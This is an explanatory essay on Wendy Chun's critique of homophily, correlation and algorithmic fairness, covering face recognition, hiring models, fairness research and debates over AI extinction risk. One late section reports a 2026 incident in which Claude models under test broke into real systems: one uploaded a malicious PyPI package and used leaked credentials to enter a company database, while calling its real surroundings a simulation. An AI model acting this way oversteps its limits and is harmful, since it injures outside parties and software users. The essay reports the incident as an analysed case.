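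Social networks also suggest friends of friends. If Ana knows both Ben and Carla, Ben and Carla are more likely than two strangers to become friends. Network scientists call this tendency triadic closure, and Facebook strengthens it by suggesting Ben and Carla to each other. Kurgan and her colleagues use a simple model to illustrate that if a network is already segregated and links between unlike people rarely form, suggesting friends of friends mostly adds links inside the existing clusters.

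Chun's account fits friend suggestions better than other recommendations. Homophily concerns who connects with whom, while collaborative filtering assumes only that people who agreed about past films will agree about the next one, even if they never meet. Chun also says that the *k*-nearest-neighbour method presumes homophily, but the method classifies a new case by looking at the most similar known cases, which can be tumours as well as people. The rise in papers on homophily coincided with the spread of recommenders, but this doesn't show that engineers took the idea from Lazarsfeld and Merton.

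### Is homophily an axiom?

Chun argues in "Queerying Homophily" that network science has turned homophily from a question into an axiom, so that its models produce segregation because they assume it. Some models do work this way. In a 2007 model by Damon Centola and colleagues, simulated people could drop a neighbour with whom they shared no cultural trait and find someone else, and the population split into cultural niches.

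Chun's main example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model. Schelling placed two kinds of coins at random on a grid and moved any coin that had too few neighbours of its own kind. Clear segregation emerged even when his rule allowed every coin to stay in a local minority. Schelling acknowledged that he had left out organised discrimination and economic inequality. Chun replies that a model without institutions can't show that institutions are blameless, and that American cities did not start from a random arrangement. She is right on both points. Schelling showed that mild preferences would be enough to segregate a city, but not how much they contributed to segregation in real American cities, where government-backed programmes had kept Black buyers out of many neighbourhoods.

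But other researchers measure homophily and break it into components. The sociologists Miller McPherson, Lynn Smith-Lovin and James Cook, whose 2001 review Chun criticises at length, distinguish two kinds. Baseline homophily is the amount that would result if people chose their friends at random from those available, and inbreeding homophily is any amount beyond that.

Addison Terrace shows why the distinction is useful and where it can mislead. Close friendships there hardly ever crossed racial lines, although a white resident who chose friends at random from the whole project would have had about as many Black friends as white ones. Compared with random choice, the separation looks like a strong preference. But Albrecht and colleagues describe how officials housed Black and white families in separate buildings, except for one building where they separated them by floor. Residents who made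 friends only in their own building would have had almost no friends of another race, even if they had no racial preference. How much of the separation looks like choice therefore depends on which pool of potential friends the researcher uses, and officials had already divided that pool by race.

Andreas Wimmer and Kevin Lewis looked for other explanations of racial homophily in the Facebook friendships of 1,640 college students. Much of what looked like racial homophily came from narrower ethnic ties, such as Chinese students befriending other Chinese students, or from shared class, region and taste. Some came from the pressure to return a friendship or befriend a friend's friend. Chun objects that this work still assumes homophily at the level of ethnicity, but Wimmer and Lewis estimated those effects from data rather than assuming them. Her case against the 2001 review is better. She points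 out that its list of causes includes geography, family and organisations but not racism.

Liu, Usunier and two colleagues at Meta's AI laboratory wanted to measure inequality between groups without knowing who belonged to which. They used homophily to do this, which Chun's account would not lead one to expect. For each person, their method averages an outcome, such as loan approval, over the whole network, giving the most weight to people with a similar position in the network. It then measures how much these averages differ between people.

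In the imaginary city, 20% of X and 80% of Y get loans. If friendships never cross group lines, everyone's local average is either 20% or 80%. One standard index of inequality, the variance divided by twice the squared mean, is then 0.09/0.5 = 0.18, the same as if the researcher had known the groups. If friendships ignore group lines, everyone's local average is about 50% and the index is close to zero, although the lender treats X just as badly.

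The researchers tested their method on networks with high and low homophily. In a network of 1,222 political blogs, where most links were to blogs on the same side, they first gave a hypothetical benefit to one side only. Using only the links, their method then changed the outcome for 32% of the blogs and cut the inequality between liberals and conservatives from 0.85 to 0.04. On the music service Deezer, where friendships showed almost no homophily by gender (0.02 on a scale where 1 is complete separation), the method reduced inequality between men and women no better than one that ignored the network.

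Liu and Usunier conclude that homophily cannot be "blindly assumed", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole field treats it as an axiom. They also cite Chun's chapter on the dangers of inferring people's characteristics from proxies. But they could tell that the method had failed on Deezer only because they had data on the users' gender. A company that used the method because it lacked such data would have to assume homophily without being able to test it.

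### Galloway's objection

In *Big Bro*, a review of *Discriminating Data*, the media theorist Alexander Galloway finds three attitudes to difference in the book. Technologists do harm when they ignore difference, and more harm when they sort people into ever finer groups. Chun's alternative to both is "a world that resonates with and in difference". Galloway asks, "How to tell the difference?", and suggests reading the book as a moral tale, because everything in it depends on separating good difference from bad. He also thinks Chun relies too much on the idea that difference resists power, although she recognises that technology companies have used difference themselves.

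The lending example offers a partial answer. A lender who records race to exclude X and a regulator who records it to catch the lender may hold identical data. They differ in what they do with it, and to whom. That is a moral standard, as Galloway says, but a familiar one, and anti-discrimination law already relies on something like it.

Chun's critique of homophily gives less guidance on how to redesign a network. In "Queerying Homophily" she asks what would happen if search engines returned the most diverse results instead of the most popular, or if links in a network represented conflict instead of friendship. An engineer building such a system would have to decide which differences counted. A feed could connect people who differ by introducing neighbours with different incomes, or by showing a Black user posts by white supremacists. Chun would presumably welcome only the first, but a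 rule that simply maximised difference could produce either.

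## Technical fairness fixes, fairness research and AI safety

Chun told The New Inquiry that mitigating bias in AI is "certainly important", but that it doesn't address the fact that biased models are often doing what they are supposed to do. Engineers can adjust the scores of a hiring model that learned from recruiters to favour men, but Chun thinks the problem to solve is in society. She says people who expect technology to solve political problems "give up on politics" and end up making things worse.

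### Face recognition and policing

Her clearest example is face recognition. In *Discriminating Data* she says that developers traditionally trained these programs on photographs of Hollywood celebrities and university undergraduates, neither of which is a very diverse group. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. More varied training photographs can narrow such gaps. Chun considers the criticism of these errors justified, but doesn't think correcting them would end discriminatory policing.

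Suppose a city has equal numbers of Black and white residents, but most police cameras are in Black neighbourhoods, so they scan 10,000 Black and 1,000 white passers-by a week. The facial recognition software wrongly matches 1% of the Black faces and 0.1% of the white ones to a list of suspects, which makes 100 false matches for Black residents and 1 for white residents. An engineer then gets the rate down to 0.1% for both groups. Black residents now have 10 false matches a week instead of 100, but that is still ten times as many as white residents have. The remaining gap comes from where the police put the cameras. Even software that never made a mistake would catch people with unpaid fines mostly in the neighbourhoods that have cameras.

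The 90 people a week who avoid a false match would have good reason to want the fix. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, describe a real case in which the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, false matches were especially likely for Black, Latino, Asian and female customers. One image of a "person of interest" set off more than 900 alerts in five days. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, so evidence about error rates helped stop an institution from using the technology at all.

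### Biased models as evidence

Chun would rather use a biased model as evidence about the institution that produced its data. She suggests this for Amazon's abandoned hiring program and for COMPAS, which she would treat as a record of bias in the American penal system.

An investigator could give the hiring program two CVs that differ only in whether the applicant was captain of the "chess club" or the "women's chess club". If the second CV scored lower, the word "women's" would be the cause. Whether the lower score also shows how Amazon's recruiters treated women depends on the data the program learned from.

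If 900 men and 100 women apply to a company and it hires 10% of each, it hires 90 men and 10 women. A program that compares successful applicants with unsuccessful ones will find no difference in hiring rates between the sexes. But a program trained only on the successful CVs, which rates new applicants by their similarity to those CVs, may rate women lower because 90% of its examples are men. That bias would reflect who applied, since the recruiters in this example treated everyone alike. Amazon's program could therefore serve as evidence of discrimination only if the company disclosed how it had built the program.

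Investigators often examine an institution's decisions directly. After complaints that the Apple Card discriminated against women, New York State's financial regulator ran a regression analysis of the lending policy and in 2021 reported no evidence of unlawful discrimination. American mortgage lenders must report data on their loans, and applicants who sued Navy Federal Credit Union for racial discrimination cited research based on those reports. Chun's proposal would be most useful where an institution has kept a model but lost or withheld the records behind it.

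### The comparison with climate models

Chun compares these uses with climate modelling. When a climate model predicts a catastrophe, she says, people want to fix "the real-world problem" rather than the model. The forecast is useful because it gives them a chance to prevent the catastrophe. A prediction that a company will keep hiring mostly men could likewise prompt the company to change how it hires.

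For this to work, people have to know which problem the forecast describes. Climate scientists can check their models against thermometers and satellites, whose readings don't depend on anyone's suspicions. A model of arrests predicts the combined result of crime and policing and cannot separate the two by itself, as in Hillside and Riverside. If it forecasts three times as many arrests in one district as in another, the city may need to prevent crime in the first, police it less, or give more attention to victims in the second. A survey of victims would help the city choose among these responses in a way that a more accurate forecast of arrests would not.

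Climate scientists also fix their models and data. They correct temperature records when a weather station moves or gets new instruments, because otherwise they would misjudge the warming that governments are trying to limit. People can both repair a model and act on its forecast, and sometimes they have to repair it first.

*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes a test that shows where the comparison fails. It contrasts a camera system that detects crimes in progress with a program that forecasts crime from historical patterns. Both make errors that affect some groups more than others. But the forecasting program's data would have no evidential value without structural injustice, whereas the camera records a current or very recent event. Temperature readings would also pass this test. Arrest records that fail it are a poor basis for deciding whom to police, but they may suit Chun's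 purpose because they can help document the injustice they depend on.

The effect of a forecast also depends on who receives it. Climate projections go to governments and the public, who can cut emissions, while a COMPAS score goes to a judge, who may jail the person it describes. A court could instead use a high score to offer drug treatment or transport to hearings, which might prevent the predicted offence. The first version of Chicago's heat list forecast who would be killed, so it could have been used in this way, but the police department itself said that officers used it to look for suspects.

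### Critics within fairness research

Many of the measures and repairs that Chun finds insufficient come from researchers around the Association for Computing Machinery's Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Some of these researchers had reached similar conclusions to hers before *Discriminating Data* came out.

At the 2019 conference, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and four colleagues described five "traps" for people who try to make algorithms fair. As Chien and colleagues explain, the "framing trap" is failing to model the entire system, for example by testing a risk score without studying the judges who use it. The "portability trap" is reusing an algorithm in a new setting without understanding the risks, and the "formalism trap" is reducing discrimination to mathematics. The other two are overlooking how a new tool changes the institution that adopts it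 and assuming that the best solution must be technical. Two of the five researchers, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had themselves helped to develop an earlier method for removing discriminatory effects from data.

Hoffmann's *Where fairness fails* (2019) draws on criticism of American anti-discrimination law. In 1978 the legal scholar Alan Freeman objected that courts looked for a blameworthy individual and a direct chain of cause and effect, and ignored the wider conditions that kept people disadvantaged. Hoffmann thinks fairness researchers repeat this mistake when they look for "bad data" or "bad algorithms" where the courts looked for "bad actors". She adds that equal error rates can have unequal consequences, because people with more money and time can more easily contest a wrong decision.

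Hoffmann made the same point about face recognition two years before Chun's book. She wrote that more representative photographs do not address the injustices of the institutions that use the technology, and noted that Buolamwini and Gebru had emphasised this limit themselves.

Chun was also not the first to argue that a biased model may be working correctly. Hoffmann cites a 2016 article in which Solon Barocas and Selbst distinguish between data mining that discriminates because the data contain errors and data mining that discriminates because it accurately reproduces existing prejudice. The wider complaint that AI practitioners treat social problems as technical ones is now common in the humanities. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a literature review, counts 20 articles that make this criticism.

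Chun's main additions are her history of correlation and homophily and her proposal to use biased models as evidence. Selbst and his colleagues object that fairness researchers leave out social context, while Chun objects that models learn that context too well and that validation counts this as success. Both objections can apply to COMPAS, since a test of its error rates leaves out how the police made the arrests, yet those arrests still affect the scores. Selbst's team would have researchers study the court before they build anything, while Chun also wants to know what they can learn from a model that already exists.

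Chun's emphasis on validation also addresses a worry that the sociologist Zajko raises in *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020). He observes that developers can deflect responsibility by talking about biased data, because this places the source of the bias outside AI. Developers choose how to validate a model, so on Chun's account they share the blame.

### The case for measurement and partial fixes

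Fairness researchers can reply that measurement gives people a way to challenge an institution. Chien and her colleagues studied 15 American lawsuits, complaints and regulatory actions over algorithmic discrimination. Under US civil rights law, a company whose practice disproportionately harms one group can defend it by showing that the business needs it. The defence fails if the plaintiffs can point to a less discriminatory alternative that serves the business about as well.

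Such alternatives may be fairly common, because models with nearly the same accuracy can treat groups quite differently. For example, two tenant-screening models might each wrongly reject 100 applicants, but one rejects 70 Black and 30 white applicants while the other rejects 50 of each. If the models are otherwise equally good, the landlord loses nothing by choosing the second. Chien and her colleagues say researchers still lack efficient ways to search for these models and want the field to develop some.

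One of their cases shows what a partial fix can achieve. SafeRent, an American tenant-screening company, used credit histories to score applicants, including people whose housing vouchers guaranteed the landlord monthly rent. Applicants sued, arguing that this disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic voucher holders. In 2024 SafeRent settled for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it screened people with vouchers. The settlement did not address why some groups have lower credit scores, but it removed one way those scores kept people from renting a home.

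Measurement also has drawbacks. Meta settled a US government case over housing adverts on Facebook by agreeing to reduce the differences between the people eligible to see an advert and those who saw it. Checking for racial differences means estimating users' race from their surnames and locations. In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, a FAccT conference paper, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) point out that almost all fairness methods need data on group membership. They warn that collecting this data can expose people's private information, put them in the wrong category and extend surveillance in the name of fairness. But they also describe how American states and local authorities often failed to record the race of Covid-19 patients, which obscured the particular vulnerability of Black, Indigenous and Latino communities.

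Other researchers accept much of the structural criticism and want to measure more. Tang, London and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, argue that auditors should look at the conditions people live in as well as attributes such as race. They warn that corrections based only on those attributes can create new structural injustices, so audits should come before corrections. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a thesis, argues that adjusting a model's outputs cannot ensure fairness by itself and that developers must also change its inputs and the connections that determine who gets noticed. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which evaluates corrections to early warning systems that outside vendors control, does not claim that fairness measures reveal structural injustice.

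None of these researchers believes that an equal error rate is enough. They differ from Chun mostly in how much they expect better measurement to achieve, and the SafeRent settlement suggests that it can bring real but limited gains.

### Slavery and the AI apocalypse

AI safety work aims to prevent severe harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. In the introduction to *Discriminating Data*, Chun treats the fear behind this work mainly as a story whose appeal needs explaining. She argues that histories of slavery and inequality fuel the idea of AI as a "coming apocalypse" in which masters lose their power.

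Part of Chun's evidence is the word "robot", which comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Karel Čapek introduced it in his 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which robots rebel and announce that the era of man is over. Engineers later called controlling and controlled circuits "master" and "slave". She also cites the literary critic Jennifer Rhee, who connects the lasting power of raced and gendered robots in the cultural imagination with the history of slavery.

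Chun then adapts a saying often credited to the critic Fredric Jameson. Because society is so unequal, she writes, people find it "easier to imagine the end of humanity" than a world without injustice or capitalism. She also thinks it is no coincidence that the people closest to the technology are among the most fearful.

These are Chun's own views from 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute does not appear to have published a position on extinction risk since then, and the Social Science Research Council does not list the subject among the institute's aims.

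As with Galton and correlation, the obvious reply is that the origin of a fear does not settle whether it is justified. Machines might be dangerous even if people whose ancestors kept slaves are quick to imagine them revolting. Two speakers in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, held that fiction and culture shape the fear, and therefore concluded that it is not a rational assessment of the risk. To support that conclusion, they would also need an argument about the machines themselves.

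Chun's history may be more useful as a warning about what to look for. The best-documented incidents so far don't involve a machine that wants its freedom, which is what someone expecting a slave revolt would watch for. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*). The testers had given each model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve a secret from a target machine. They told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

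In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation, despite clear evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger evidence that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible real-world harm more often but still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

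Anthropic attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide their actions. The models were running without the safeguards of the released versions, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a later simulation of a similar test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

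This is direct evidence that an AI system can do serious harm to outsiders while pursuing a task, although it falls well short of showing that AI could end humanity. It also shows a weakness in testing that resembles Chun's complaint about validation, since good results on the cases developers included were a poor guide to a case they had left out. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misalignment this severe, partly because none combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

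Some of the academic case for existential risk is weaker. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) summarises a review in which Jascha Bareis and his team examined 81 peer-reviewed papers and found bold claims that often lacked support. But the review came out in February, months before Anthropic disclosed the incidents.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of AI safety often say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms such as discrimination. Chun's remark about what is easier to imagine is related, but she is explaining why apocalyptic stories appeal to people, not how the stories affect their other concerns.

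Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how significant they would be.

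The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
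| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occurred (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The fall of 0.42 would have supported the distraction claim, but its adjusted *p*-value of 0.051 narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05. The fall did not recur in the larger third study, where participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

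The experiments measured how individuals responded to a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the charge against AI companies. He compares them with the tobacco firms that responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research, and says AI companies instead flood public debate with possible future risks.

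*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Such talk would first have to increase hype and investment, give technology executives more influence over policy, or lead companies to steer debate towards the future. That effect would then have to reduce efforts against present harms. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation could reduce these efforts, but doubts that companies are ignoring the present, because their recent statements show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. To find out whether institutions have been distracted, researchers would need different data, such as how funders divided their grants between discrimination and extinction risk before and after ChatGPT.
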